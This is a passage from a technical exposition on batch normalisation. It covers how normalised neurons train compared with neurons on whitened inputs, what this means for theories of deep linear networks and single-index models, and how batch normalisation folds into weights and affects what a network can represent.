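To compare how the two neurons learn, we follow u during gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent as the step size goes to zero. Let F(u) be the loss as a function of u, with γ and β held fixed, and let ∇F be its gradient. Let P = I − uuᵀ, the matrix that removes a vector's component along u.

1. A small change dw in the weights changes u by du = (1/σ)PΣ^(1/2)dw. The matrix P appears because the length of u cannot change.
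2. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss with respect to w is (1/σ)Σ^(1/2)P∇F.
3. Gradient flow moves w against this gradient. Substituting this movement for dw in the first step gives

du/dt = −(1/σ²) PΣP ∇F(u)

For a weight-normalised neuron on whitened data, with direction vector v, the same calculation gives

du/dt = −(1/‖v‖²) P ∇F(u)

The factors 1/σ² and 1/‖v‖² change only the speed of movement, while Σ in the first equation also changes its direction. Both neurons have the same stationary points, because PΣP∇F is zero only if P∇F is zero, but they generally take different paths. If several directions fit the training data equally well, the path can affect which of them the neuron learns.

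The first equation also implies that the loss falls at the rate (P∇F)ᵀΣ(P∇F)/σ². For the same σ and gradient size, the loss falls 100 times as fast along a direction with variance 100 as along one with variance 1. The same imbalance slows ordinary gradient descent on unwhitened data.

With two features, u moves on a circle. When u is (1, 1)/√2, it can only turn towards or away from (1, −1)/√2, a direction in which the data have variance 0.1. When u is (1, −1)/√2, it turns along (1, 1)/√2, where the variance is 1.9. The same gradient therefore turns u 19 times as fast in the second position as in the first, if σ is the same in both. If the weight vectors w have the same length instead, the factor 1/σ² multiplies the ratio by another 19, making it 361.

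In *Gradient-Based Feature Learning under Structured Data*, Mousavi-Hosseini, Wu and colleagues (2023) derived this flow for a neuron with Gaussian inputs that must find the one direction on which its target depends. They multiplied the gradient by σ² to cancel the changing speed factor. In their result, training time is proportional to 1/λmin, where λmin is the smallest eigenvalue of Σ. The largest eigenvalue in their main example is 1, so training time there is proportional to the condition number.

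They then preconditioned the gradient as well, multiplying it by Σ⁻¹. Substituting this into the derivation gives du/dt = −P∇F(u), the path a neuron follows when trained on whitened data. The training time no longer depends on the condition number, and the theory requires fewer training examples. BN alone therefore gives the neuron the same function it would have on whitened data, but the neuron needs preconditioning to follow the same path during training.

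### Least squares with an adaptive step size

The flow equation does not give the training time with finite steps. Kohler, Daneshmand and colleagues (2018) answered this for several simple models in *Exponential convergence rates for Batch Normalization*. They treated BN as a reparametrisation that replaces a neuron's weights with γw/σ, so w sets only the direction of the weights and γ sets their length. Their analysis uses the exact variance, not mini-batch estimates.

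In least squares with centred inputs, let b be the average of yx, where y is the target. For any w, the best scale is γ = bᵀw/σ. With that choice the loss becomes a constant minus

(bᵀw)²/(wᵀΣw)

This ratio is a generalised Rayleigh quotient. In whitened coordinates it equals ‖Σ^(−1/2)b‖² cos²θ, where θ is the angle between u and its best direction. The excess loss is therefore proportional to sin²θ, so training only has to change the direction of u.

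The loss is not convex in w, so gradient descent might have been slower than on the original problem. Kohler and colleagues proved that it need not be. If bᵀw is not zero at the start, the excess loss after t steps is at most

(1 − λmin/λmax)^(2t)

times its initial value, where λmax is the largest eigenvalue of Σ. Ordinary gradient descent with step size 1/λmax has the same bound, because the excess loss is quadratic in the error in the weights.

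The result requires a step size that changes at every step:

η = σ⁴ / (2λmax(bᵀw)²)

This rule exactly cancels the effect of the current w on the speed of learning. In the proof, each step multiplies an error vector by I − Σ/λmax, as ordinary gradient descent does. The theorem therefore shows that BN does no harm in least squares, but gives no reason to prefer it.

### Linear classifiers

Kohler and colleagues found a larger difference for learning halfspaces, which means separating two classes by the sign of a weighted sum. The labels y are 1 or −1, and training minimises the average of φ(−yvᵀx), where v is the weight vector and φ is a smooth loss with a bounded slope, such as the logistic loss or the sigmoid. Kohler and colleagues assumed that yx has a Gaussian distribution, which holds if the two classes are Gaussian with equal covariances and opposite means.

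Under this assumption, a form of integration by parts called Stein's lemma shows that the gradient with respect to v is

−c₁b + c₂Σv

where c₁ and c₂ are numbers that depend on the loss function and the current weights. At a stationary point the gradient is zero, so v must lie on the line through Σ⁻¹b. That is also the line on which the least-squares solution lies. With BN, v = γw/σ, and the projection in the gradient removes the term containing Σw. What remains is a multiple of the least-squares gradient, so with a suitable step size w follows exactly the same path as in least squares.

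The suitable step size is

σ³ / (λmax γ c₁ bᵀw)

After each step, the algorithm finds γ by bisection, which repeatedly halves a search interval. The size of the gradient then falls by at least a constant factor per step, which is called linear convergence. Reaching a gradient of size δ takes on the order of log²(1/δ) gradient computations, compared with 1/δ² in the general guarantee for ordinary gradient descent on smooth losses.

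This comparison overstates the benefit of BN, because the guarantee for ordinary gradient descent does not assume Gaussian data. In logistic regression on Gaussian data, the loss has positive curvature in every direction at its minimum, so ordinary gradient descent also converges linearly once it is close to that minimum.

Kohler and colleagues compared the methods on synthetic Gaussian data and on a9a, a standard data set with 32,561 examples and 123 features. Their algorithm, modified to take several gradient steps on γ instead of using bisection, sped up training even on a9a, which is not Gaussian. But BN with fixed step sizes performed about as well as ordinary gradient descent, and so did weight normalisation. They concluded that the adaptive step sizes matter more than separating length from direction, which does not produce the full gain by itself.

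The researchers could not extend the proof to weight normalisation. The weight-normalised gradient removes the component along w instead of the term containing Σw, so it is no longer aligned with the least-squares gradient. This obstacle does not arise on whitened data, where Σw = w.

### Least squares with a fixed step size

Cai, Li and Shen (2018), in *A Quantitative Analysis of the Effect of Batch Normalization on Gradient Descent*, studied the same least-squares problem with fixed step sizes, as in ordinary training. Unlike Kohler and colleagues, they found that BN can converge faster than gradient descent with the best possible step size, for two reasons.

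The first reason concerns the final phase of training. With BN, the length of w has no effect on the loss, so one direction in weight space needs no learning. Let w* be the least-squares solution. Near it, the matrix that governs convergence is not Σ but

Σ* = Σ − Σw*w*ᵀΣ/(w*ᵀΣw*)

This matrix has one zero eigenvalue, in the direction of w*. Its other eigenvalues are the nonzero eigenvalues of PΣP from the flow equation, taken at the solution. They all lie between the smallest and largest eigenvalues of Σ, so the condition number of Σ*, excluding the zero eigenvalue, is never worse than that of Σ, and for almost all targets it is better.

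Suppose three uncorrelated features have variances 100, 10 and 1, and each contributes equally to the variance of the best prediction. The table shows the last phase of training, when the effective step size is one over the largest eigenvalue.

| Method | Nonzero eigenvalues | Condition number | Steps to cut the slowest error a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gradient descent | 100, 10 and 1 | 100 | about 460 |
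| With BN | 68.6 and 5.4 | 12.7 | about 56 |
| Either method on whitened data | all 1 | 1 | 1 |

The gain is large here because BN removes one of only three directions. With many features, the gain can be very small. At best, BN reduces the condition number to the ratio of the second-largest to the second-smallest eigenvalue of Σ. If 100 features have variances spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale from 1 to 10,000, that ratio is about 8,300, so BN reduces the condition number by at most 17%. Whitening would reduce it to 1.

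The second reason concerns step size. Ordinary gradient descent needs a step size below 2/λmax to converge, but Cai and colleagues proved that BN converges with any step size for w, as long as the step size for γ is at most 1. If the step size for γ is exactly 1, BN reaches an optimal solution from almost every starting point.

Two properties explain this. Rescaling w leaves the loss unchanged, so the gradient is perpendicular to w and each step makes w longer. A longer w turns more slowly: multiplying its length by 10 has the same effect on the path of u as dividing the step size by 100. If the steps are too large, w grows until they are effectively small enough. Salimans and Kingma had described the same mechanism for weight normalisation. *A Link between Shock-wave Theory and Symmetry-reduced Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Miyagawa, 2026) states the invariance to rescaling only for BN without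 ε. Cai and colleagues found that ε disturbed this invariance in a small convolutional network when the initial weights were small.

With an extremely large step size η, training converges slowly instead of diverging. The first step makes the length of w roughly proportional to η, so the effective step size afterwards is of order η/η² = 1/η. A range of intermediate step sizes works about equally well. By an approximate calculation, the ratio of the largest to the smallest step size in this range grows in proportion to the number of features, if the spread of eigenvalues stays the same. Cai and colleagues observed similar growth with width in networks with one hidden layer trained on handwritten digits.

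The two analyses are compatible. The step-size rule of Kohler and colleagues holds the effective step size at 1/λmax, so their result cannot show any benefit from BN's tolerance of different step sizes. Their bound also uses the eigenvalues of Σ throughout training, so it does not reflect the better conditioning near the solution. Cai and colleagues avoided adaptive step sizes because fixing the effective step size makes convergence easy to prove but obscures what BN itself contributes. Their faster rate applies only near the solution, and the size of the gain depends on the data.

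### A whole layer

If several neurons share the input x, the identity applies to each of them. If U is the matrix whose rows are their unit vectors u, the layer computes Uz, then scales and shifts each neuron's output. For a convolutional layer, x is the patch of the image under the filter, and Σ is the covariance of patches over all positions and images.

The outputs of such a layer need not be white, because the correlation between two neurons is the cosine of the angle between their unit vectors. In the two-feature example, neurons with weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) copy the inputs. Their unit vectors are (0.85, 0.53) and (0.53, 0.85), with a cosine of 0.9, so the outputs are as correlated as the inputs.

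Training may increase such correlations. Kohler and colleagues analysed a network with one hidden layer of tanh units and fixed output weights, again with yx Gaussian. At a stationary point, the weight vectors of all the hidden units are multiples of Σ⁻¹b, so the pre-activations of any two units with nonzero weights have a correlation of 1 or −1. BN does not change that correlation. Their convergence result for this network applies to a procedure that, unlike ordinary training, optimises one unit at a time, while the earlier units stay at stationary points and the later ones have zero weights.

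In a deep network, changes to the weights of earlier layers change Σ, the whitened data z and the vector u, even if w stays fixed. For example, if the correlation between the two features fell from 0.9 to 0, the neuron with weights (1, 0) would go from u = (0.85, 0.53) to u = (1, 0). The flow equation for u then needs an extra term for the change in Σ. It holds as derived only for the first layer, whose inputs are the fixed data, and even there the loss F changes as the other layers learn.

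Kohler and colleagues measured this kind of dependence in a network with six hidden layers of 50 units, trained on CIFAR-10. They calculated how strongly the gradient for the direction of a middle layer's weights depended on the weights of each other layer. With BN, the dependence on later layers mostly declined during training, especially in the first 1,000 steps. Without BN, it stayed high. The dependence on earlier layers was much stronger. BN may therefore make a layer's task less sensitive to the layers after it, but the layer still has to adapt to changes in its inputs.

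Salimans and Kingma likewise noted that BN and weight normalisation are usually not exactly equivalent in deeper networks.

### Mini-batch statistics

During training, the identity holds with the mini-batch's own mean and covariance in place of μ and Σ, so each mini-batch has its own version of the whitened data.

For a Gaussian pre-activation and a batch of 32 independent examples, the estimated mean is typically off by about 0.18 standard deviations, and the estimated standard deviation by about 13%. Salimans and Kingma pointed to this noise as a difference between batch normalisation and weight normalisation, which divides by the length of the weight vector and so involves no sampling. The convergence theorems of Kohler and colleagues and of Cai and colleagues do not cover this noise, because they use exact statistics.

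When a mini-batch has too few examples for its covariance matrix to have an inverse, the identity requires a pseudo-inverse, which whitens only the directions in which the mini-batch varies. Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues allowed for an estimated covariance, but they estimated it once from a large sample. The squared error from this estimate is of order d/n′, where n′ is the number of examples used. With d = 512 and n′ = 32, that would be 16, which is too large to give a useful guarantee.

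BN needs only one variance per neuron. If w does not depend on the mini-batch, the squared relative error of that variance is of order 1/32, regardless of the number of features. The neuron's output can therefore be close to what exact whitening would give, even when the mini-batch is far too small to whiten the data.

At inference, BN uses stored statistics. If the stored mean and variance match those of the new data, a batch-normalised neuron is the same as a neuron on whitened data, apart from the effect of ε. If the new data have a different mean or covariance, BN still normalises with the stored statistics, so the neuron's output generally no longer has mean β and standard deviation |γ|.

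## Does batch normalisation justify theories that assume whitened inputs?

In general, batch normalisation (BN) does not justify theories that assume whitened inputs, meaning inputs whose covariance is the identity. This assumption is central to theories of deep linear networks and of single-index models. BN does not give the inputs that covariance or make the network train as if they had it. It does make the typical size of a neuron's output independent of the direction of its weights, a property that some proofs get from white inputs. But the original covariance still affects how fast the weights move and how close random initial weights are to the target.

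### Deep linear networks

Without nonlinearities, a deep network can represent only linear functions, but its training is still nonlinear because the weight matrices multiply each other. The loss can plateau for a long time and then fall suddenly, as it often does in ordinary networks. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, solved the equations for this behaviour.

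Their basic network has two layers and computes W₂W₁x. Let Σ be the covariance of the centred inputs, and let C be the average of yxᵀ, which describes how the targets y vary with the inputs. Under gradient flow on the squared error, the weights change according to

τ dW₁/dt = W₂ᵀ(C − W₂W₁Σ)

τ dW₂/dt = (C − W₂W₁Σ)W₁ᵀ

where τ sets the time scale. These equations are hard to solve because every weight affects every other. Whitened inputs make it possible to separate them:

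1. The singular value decomposition of C pairs each of several perpendicular input directions with an output direction and a strength c. Each pair is called a mode.
2. In coordinates that follow these directions, C becomes diagonal and Σ becomes VᵀΣV, where the columns of V are the input directions.
3. If Σ = I, then VᵀΣV = I for every possible V, so the inputs do not link one mode to another, whatever the task.
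4. Modes can still compete for hidden units. If each mode starts with its own perpendicular direction in the hidden layer, they never interact.

Each mode then depends on two numbers: a, the weight from its input direction to the hidden layer, and b, the weight from there to its output direction. They obey

τ da/dt = b(c − ab) and τ db/dt = a(c − ab)

If a and b start equal, their product q = ab follows

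τ dq/dt = 2q(c − q)

The solution is an S-shaped curve that rises from a small initial value q₀ to c in a time roughly proportional to 1/c. With q₀ = 0.001, a mode of strength 3 is half learned at time 1.33τ, and a mode of strength 1 at 3.45τ. Saxe and colleagues found that these curves also closely matched linear networks with small random initial weights, and roughly matched a tanh network trained on the same 32 orthogonal input patterns. They warned that the agreement with nonlinear networks probably depends on the task.

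Later papers also assume whitened inputs. *A Convergence Analysis of Gradient Descent for Deep Linear Neural Networks* (Arora, Cohen and colleagues, 2018) proves that gradient descent converges quickly for linear networks of any depth, given suitable layer widths and initial weights. *From Lazy to Rich* (2024) solves the two-layer case for a broader family of initial weights.

Identity covariance is more than the solution strictly needs. Saxe and colleagues showed that the modes also separate if their input directions are eigenvectors of Σ, even when the variances differ. They found that this condition holds approximately for handwritten digits. If the inputs have variance v along a mode's direction, the equation becomes

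τ dq/dt = 2q(c − vq)

Whitening such data can change the order in which a network learns. Suppose one output equals the first feature, which has variance 4, and another equals three times the second feature, which has variance 1. If the features are uncorrelated, the outputs have strengths 4 and 3, and the network has half learned the first by 0.86τ and the second by 1.33τ. Whitening halves the first feature, which reduces the first output's strength to 2. The second output still takes 1.33τ, but the first now takes 1.90τ, so the network learns them in the opposite order. A theory that assumes whitened inputs would predict the wrong order for a network trained on the original data.

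Standardising the inputs does not guarantee even the weaker condition. For two standardised features with a correlation of 0.9, the eigenvectors of Σ point along (1, 1) and (1, −1). If the target is the first feature, C is (1, 0.9), which points along neither.

Adding BN to the hidden layer would change the equations. With a single standardised input x, a normalised hidden unit outputs γx or −γx, whatever the size of its weight, so the scale γ takes the place of a. Since γ usually starts at 1 instead of a small value, the product grows steadily from the start and the initial plateau disappears.

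### Single-index models

In a single-index model, the target is y = g(uᵀx) plus noise, where u is an unknown unit vector and g is the link function. The target therefore depends on the input x only through its component along u. This is a simple way to test whether a network can find a relevant feature among many irrelevant ones. Most results assume that x is Gaussian with identity covariance.

The difficulty depends on g. Any reasonable function of a standard Gaussian number z is a weighted sum of Hermite polynomials, which are uncorrelated with each other under the Gaussian distribution. After the constant, the first three are z, z² − 1 and z³ − 3z, up to scaling. The information exponent s is the degree of the first non-constant polynomial with a nonzero weight in g. *Improved high-dimensional estimation with Langevin dynamics and stochastic weight averaging* (2026) gives several examples:

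- The identity function and ReLU have exponent 1.
- The absolute value and the square have exponent 2.
- The function z²e^(−z²) has exponent 4.

A large exponent makes the target hard to find because it weakens the gradient at the start of training. Let m be the cosine between a neuron's unit weight vector w and the target direction u. In d dimensions, a random w has an m of about 1/√d. As Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues explain, the part of the gradient that points towards u is then of order m^(s−1), while the sampling error from n examples is of order √(d/n). For the signal to exceed the error, n must be at least about

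d × m^(−2(s−1)) = d × d^(s−1) = d^s

With 1,000 features and s = 3, that is a billion examples. An earlier theorem gives this requirement for full-batch gradient flow when s is at least 3.

The exact power also depends on the algorithm. *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries* (2026) proves that stochastic gradient descent (SGD) needs roughly d^(s−1) steps when s is at least 2. Transforming the labels before training can lower s. For example, s is 3 for y = z³ − 3z but 2 for y². The lowest s that such a transformation can achieve is called the generative exponent. According to *High-dimensional learning dynamics of multi-pass Stochastic Gradient Descent in multi-index models* (2026), it governs some methods that reuse examples.

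### Failure and repair with a spike in the covariance

Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues replaced the identity covariance with

Σ = (I + κθθᵀ)/(1 + κ)

which gives the inputs 1 + κ times as much variance along one unit direction θ, the spike, as along any other. They first considered the apparently favourable case in which the spike points exactly along the target direction u. A ReLU neuron trained by gradient flow on the squared error, with its weight vector kept at length 1, nevertheless fails if s is above 2 and κ is moderate. With probability at least 0.99 over the random initial weights, its cosine with u never rises above the order of 1/√d, even with unlimited data. "Moderate" here means that κ is at least a constant and at most of order d^((s−2)/(s−1)). For s = 4 and d = 10,000, the upper limit is of the order of 460.

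The failure comes from a term in the loss that is harmless when the inputs are white. If φ is the neuron's nonlinearity, the squared error equals, apart from a constant,

average of ½φ(wᵀx)² − average of φ(wᵀx)y

With white Gaussian inputs and a weight vector of length 1, the first average is the same for every direction of w, so training only has to increase the correlation between output and target. With a spike, the neuron's outputs get larger as w turns towards it, which increases the first average and pushes w away. Near the start, the cosine m changes at a rate of roughly

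k(√κ m)^(s−1) − m/2

where k is a constant that depends on the two nonlinear functions. If s = 4, κ = 10 and m = 0.01, the attraction is about 0.00003 (times k) and the repulsion is 0.005.

Dividing wᵀx by its standard deviation, as BN does, removes the repulsion, because the neuron's average squared output is then the same whichever direction w points. Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues proved that a neuron normalised this way finds u, given enough data and an initial cosine of the right sign. They describe their method as closely related to BN but not identical. For instance, it has no learned scale and shift, and its gradient omits the squared-output term, which the normalisation makes constant. The result supports a limited justification for using isotropic theory with BN, namely that normalisation restores the symmetry that the isotropic proofs rely on.

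It does not restore the isotropic sample size. The normalised neuron needs about

d × (condition number of Σ)² × m₀^(−2(s−1))

examples, where m₀ is the initial cosine between the neuron and the target direction in whitened coordinates. The condition number appears because Σ remains in the gradient, as the one-neuron calculation showed. Preconditioning with the inverse covariance removes this factor.

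The initial cosine m₀ still depends on Σ, even with preconditioning. If the spike lies along u, whitening compresses the data along u by a factor of about √κ relative to other directions, and the neuron's whitened weight along u grows by the same factor. With d = 10,000 and κ = 40, a typical initial cosine of 0.01 becomes about 0.06 in whitened coordinates. A theory that starts from whitened data with a random weight vector leaves out this increase.

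### Plain gradient descent

Constraining the weights to length 1 makes proofs easier, but ordinary training does not do this. Braun, Minh and Imaizumi (2025), in *Learning a Single Index Model from Anisotropic Data*, studied a single ReLU neuron with unconstrained weights, trained by plain SGD with one new example per step. They proved that it reaches a cosine with the target, measured in whitened coordinates, that does not shrink as d grows. The algorithm does not need to estimate Σ. For s of at least 3, it needs slightly more than

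m₀^(−2(s−2)) × tr(Σ)/(uᵀΣu)

steps, where tr(Σ) is the sum of the variances. The second factor acts as an effective dimension. It equals d for white inputs but can be much smaller if a few directions, including the target's, hold most of the variance.

Braun and colleagues also changed the loss, so their result does not contradict the failure on the unit sphere. They used the correlation loss, 1 − yŷ, where ŷ is the neuron's output. This loss has no squared-output term, so it does not produce the repulsion that trapped the constrained neuron. Their theorem therefore does not show that letting the weights change length is enough by itself. Letting the length change might also help with the squared error, because a ReLU neuron's repulsive term grows with the square of the weights' length, while the correlation term grows only in proportion to the length. Repulsion is therefore weak while the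 weights are short.

Braun and colleagues' theorem also assumes that the variance along the target direction is a fixed fraction of the largest variance. This excludes targets that depend on a direction in which the inputs barely vary. For such targets, they suggest that estimating Σ and correcting for it would be more efficient.

The table applies these formulas to a link function with s = 4 and a spike of κ = d^0.4, which is about 40 for 10,000 features. It shows roughly how many examples each theorem requires, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors.

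| Training | White inputs | Spike along the target direction | Spike in an unrelated direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of length 1, squared error | d^4 | fails with any amount of data | not covered |
| Normalised neuron | d^4 | d^3.6 | d^4.8 |
| Normalised neuron with preconditioning | d^4 | d^2.8 | d^4 |
| Plain SGD, correlation loss | d^3 | d^1.8 | not covered |

For a normalised neuron, assuming white inputs would overestimate the data needed when the spike lies along the target and underestimate it when the spike is unrelated to the target. The table gives sample sizes that are sufficient for different procedures, so it does not rank the methods. Braun and colleagues describe their bound as generally weaker than that of Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues, although the published formulas give a smaller number for their bound in this example.

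A simulation by Braun and colleagues is consistent with the middle column. It used 1,000 features, 40,000 examples and a quadratic link function. Plain SGD aligned with the target much faster when the inputs had a spike of κ = 6 along the target direction than when they were white.

### Layer-wise preconditioning and a test of batch normalisation

Zhang, Moniri and colleagues (2025), in *On The Concurrence of Layer-wise Preconditioning Methods and Provable Feature Learning*, reached a less favourable conclusion about SGD. They studied the first layer of a two-layer network after one gradient step on a large batch. The step approximately adds one learned direction to the random initial weights. If the link function has a linear part (s = 1), that direction is proportional to the average of yx, which for Gaussian inputs points along Σu instead of u.

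They assumed that u is random and unrelated to Σ. With many more examples than features, the cosine between the learned direction and u is then

(average eigenvalue of Σ) / (root-mean-square eigenvalue of Σ)

The cosine equals 1 only if all the eigenvalues are equal. If half of them are 1.5 and half are 0.5, it is 0.89. If 100 eigenvalues are spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale from 1 to 100,000, it is about 0.4, and more data will not raise it.

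Multiplying the gradient by Σ⁻¹ turns Σu back into u. This is one half of KFAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), which preconditions each layer's weight matrix separately. One factor is the inverse covariance of the layer's inputs, and the other corrects for unequal curvature on the output side. In simulations with 200 features and 6,000 examples, the direction learned by SGD became less accurate as the eigenvalues spread out, while the KFAC direction stayed accurate.

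For success, the theorems of Braun and colleagues require only some fixed positive alignment after many steps, measured in whitened coordinates, whereas those of Zhang and colleagues require the exact direction in the original coordinates after one step. A cosine of 0.4 would count as success by the first standard but as a poor feature by the second.

Zhang and colleagues tested BN on a different problem, linear representation learning. The targets are y = FGx plus noise, where G reduces the inputs to a few features and F maps those features to the outputs. The aim is to find the subspace spanned by the rows of G, so that a new task can reuse it. The experiment had the following design:

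- The inputs had 100 features, the representation 8 and the output 15. Each batch contained 1,024 examples.
- The input covariance had eigenvalues spaced logarithmically from 1 to 100,000, along randomly rotated axes.
- The baseline method alternated between fitting F by least squares and taking a gradient step on G, with a learning rate of 0.01. Zhang and colleagues ran it with and without BN and compared it with KFAC.
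- They tracked the training loss and the distance between the learned and true subspaces, which is 0 if they coincide and 1 if the learned subspace contains a direction perpendicular to the true one.

With BN, the baseline's training loss converged, but its subspace distance did not. KFAC succeeded on both measures. Zhang and colleagues plot these results as curves without stating final values, so the difference is hard to quantify. They conclude that BN only mildly reduces the problems of SGD and may even harm generalisation.

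Their explanation is that BN approximately whitens the inputs, which helps the loss converge but changes the representation the network has to learn. In whitened coordinates v = Σ^(−1/2)x, the target FGx becomes FGΣ^(1/2)v, so the network learns the rows of GΣ^(1/2) instead of those of G. A new task whose inputs have a different covariance Σ′ would need GΣ′^(1/2), so after whitening the two tasks no longer share a representation.

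This argument is correct for full whitening if each task's data are whitened with their own covariance. It does not apply if the network keeps the whitening matrix from the first task, because the combined map GΣ^(1/2)Σ^(−1/2) is then G, which the new task can reuse. BN similarly keeps its stored statistics at inference, but this exception no longer holds if the network recomputes them on the new data.

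BN also probably did little whitening in this experiment. The axes of the covariance were rotated at random, so each of the 100 features mixed all the axes, and the features' variances would typically differ from their mean by only about 30%. Standardising features with such similar scales would leave the condition number, originally 100,000, in the tens of thousands or higher. The failure more likely happened because the inputs were still badly conditioned. Directions with little variance contribute little to the training loss, so the loss can become small while the learned subspace is still wrong in those directions.

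Zhang and colleagues proved that even with white inputs and unlimited data, the alternating method with a fixed learning rate can be slow if F is badly conditioned. If the largest eigenvalue of FᵀF is 100 times the smallest, then from some starting points the subspace distance shrinks by at most 4% per step on average. KFAC avoids this with its output-side factor, although the proof requires a starting point already close to the solution.

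### From batch normalisation to white inputs

Using BN does not justify assuming that a network's inputs are white. The first reason is that both families of theory make this assumption about the data that enter the network, and BN usually comes after the first layer's weights, so it leaves those data unchanged. Whitening the data set before training would satisfy the assumption about covariance exactly, as Saxe and colleagues point out.

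Even then, the theory would describe a different target. In a single-index model, whitening transforms the target direction just as it transforms a neuron's weights. In the earlier example of two features with a correlation of 0.9, a target that depends only on the first original feature depends on both whitened features. Any further assumption about the target, such as that it uses only a few features, has to hold for the whitened features.

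The information exponent also requires Gaussian data, and whitening does not make data Gaussian. Suppose each feature is independently 1 or −1 with equal probability. These inputs are white, but the exponents are misleading for targets that depend only on the first feature, x₁. The function x₁² − 1 has exponent 2, but here it is always zero, so there is nothing to learn. The function x₁³ − 3x₁ has exponent 3, but here it equals −2x₁, which is linear and easy to learn.

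The Gaussian theory can still be accurate when the relevant directions combine many independent features, because such sums are nearly Gaussian. *Universality of high-dimensional scaling limits of stochastic gradient descent* (2025) proves that, from random initial weights, SGD on independent features with mean zero and variance one has the same high-dimensional limit as on Gaussian features. The example with x₁ shows that this cannot hold for every target direction. The theorem also assumes independent features, while whitening guarantees only that they are uncorrelated, which is a weaker condition. Theorists have also begun to drop the Gaussian assumption. *From Information to Generative Exponent* (2025) describes recent lower bounds for single-index models whose inputs are spherically symmetric but not Gaussian.

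The theory's assumption may also fail for a later layer, whose inputs do come from a layer with BN. Those inputs change during training, and they need not be white even if the data are. The two-layer linear network of Saxe and colleagues is an example. With white inputs, the variance of the hidden layer along each mode's direction is a², which equals q when a and b are equal. Suppose there are two modes of strengths 3 and 1, and two hidden units that receive the sum and the difference of the modes, divided by √2. The variances along both modes start at 0.001, so the units are uncorrelated. At time 1.5τ, the variances are about 2.19 and 0.02, and the correlation between the units is 0.98. By the end of training, the variances are 3 and 1, and the correlation has fallen to 0.5. Standardising each unit's output would not remove these correlations.

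## Can a batch-normalised network represent different functions?

Once training has ended, a network with BN can represent the same functions as it could without BN. During training, however, the output for each example also depends on the rest of its mini-batch. If full whitening is applied between the weights and the nonlinearity, and followed only by a scale and shift for each unit, a layer of a given width cannot represent some functions that it could with BN.

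### Folding batch normalisation into the weights

At inference, BN computes y = ax + c for each feature, where a and c are fixed numbers. This is an affine map, which means a linear map plus a constant. If x is the pre-activation wᵀu + b of a unit with inputs u, then

y = (aw)ᵀu + (ab + c)

An ordinary unit with weights aw and constant term ab + c therefore computes the same output. *Integer Quantization for Deep Learning Inference* (2020) gives this formula for fully connected layers and notes that it also works for convolutions, where each channel has its own a and c.

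For example, suppose a unit has the pre-activation 2u₁ − u₂, with a stored mean of 3 and a stored variance of 4. If γ = 0.5 and β = 1, then a = 0.25 and c = 0.25, ignoring ε. The folded unit computes 0.5u₁ − 0.25u₂ + 0.25.

Engineers routinely fold BN into a network's weights before they deploy it. According to *A White Paper on Neural Network Quantization* (2021), folding removes BN from the network entirely, which saves computation and data movement. *HaShiFlex* (2025) uses folding in the design of a chip that only runs trained networks. On low-precision hardware, rounding has to happen after folding, so *Quantization and Training of Neural Networks for Efficient Integer-Arithmetic-Only Inference* (2017) simulates the folded weights during training.

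If BN comes after the nonlinearity, its scale and shift fold into the next layer's weights instead. In some residual networks, BN normalises a sum just before a nonlinearity, while a skip connection carries the same sum forward unnormalised. Neither neighbouring layer can then fully absorb BN, so the equivalent network without BN needs a separate fixed scale and shift at that point.

### Recovering any ordinary network

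Folding shows that BN adds no new functions. To show that it removes none, we take any network without BN, insert BN before each nonlinearity and keep the weights as they are. Starting from the first layer, we set

γ = √(Var[x] + ε) and β = E[x]

for each unit, where E[x] and Var[x] are the stored mean and variance of its pre-activation x. BN divides x − E[x] by √(Var[x] + ε), γ multiplies it by the same number, and β adds the mean back, so the output is x. The first layer's outputs are therefore unchanged. The second layer then has the same pre-activations as before, so the same settings work there, and so on through the network.

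Ioffe and Szegedy give this argument with γ = √Var[x], which leaves out ε. With ε = 0.001 and a variance of 0.01, their setting would shrink deviations from the mean by about 5%. Setting γ = √(Var[x] + ε) makes the recovery exact.

A unit that has the same pre-activation for every training example has zero variance, so without ε, BN would divide by zero. Defining the unit's output as β would give the right value on the training data, but not on new inputs for which the pre-activation varies. With ε, setting γ = √ε recovers the unit for all inputs.

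BN therefore changes the parameters that describe a function but not the set of functions the network can represent. A unit with 10 inputs has 12 learned parameters with BN (10 weights, γ and β) and 11 without it. The extra parameter is redundant because γ and the length of the weight vector both control the scale of the output.

### What the scale and shift contribute

Without γ and β, BN can restrict the functions a network can represent. Ioffe and Szegedy note that standardising the inputs of a logistic sigmoid, an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1, would confine it to its nearly linear middle part. For inputs between −1 and 1, the sigmoid stays within 0.02 of the straight line ½ + x/4, and about 68% of a standard Gaussian lies in that range.

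Without the learned scale γ, a sigmoid unit with normalised inputs could not act as a sharp threshold. With γ = 1, about 95% of Gaussian inputs fall between −2 and 2, where the sigmoid outputs values between 0.12 and 0.88. With γ = 10, only 16% do, and the unit outputs nearly 0 or nearly 1 for most examples. The next layer's weights cannot replace γ, because they rescale the sigmoid's output rather than its input.

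For ReLU, a positive γ is unnecessary. ReLU(γx) equals γReLU(x), so without a shift the next layer's weights can supply the factor. A network with one input and one hidden layer shows why the shift β is essential. Without β, each hidden unit computes ReLU of (x − μ)/σ or of its negative, whatever its weight and constant term, so its slope changes only at the data mean μ. The network then cannot represent a hat-shaped function, which rises from zero to a peak and returns to zero, because that function's slope changes at three points. With β, a unit's slope can change at μ − βσ/γ, or at μ + βσ/γ if its weight is negative.

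Qi, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Time Batch Normalization Reshapes Local Partition Geometry in Piecewise-Affine Networks*, prove the corresponding result for any number of inputs. For a given mini-batch, the inputs at which a ReLU unit switches on form a flat surface. Its distance from the batch mean is |β/γ| times the spread of the batch along the unit's weight vector. Since β/γ can take any value, BN changes which parameter controls the surface's position without ruling out any position.

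### In training, the network is a function of batches

A network with one input computes ReLU(BN(x)), with γ = 1 and β = 0. The table shows its outputs in training mode for three mini-batches.

| Mini-batch | Standardised values | Outputs | Output for the input 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2 | −1.22, 0, 1.22 | 0, 0, 1.22 | 1.22 |
| 1, 2, 3 | −1.22, 0, 1.22 | 0, 0, 1.22 | 0 |
| 2, 3, 4 | −1.22, 0, 1.22 | 0, 0, 1.22 | 0 |

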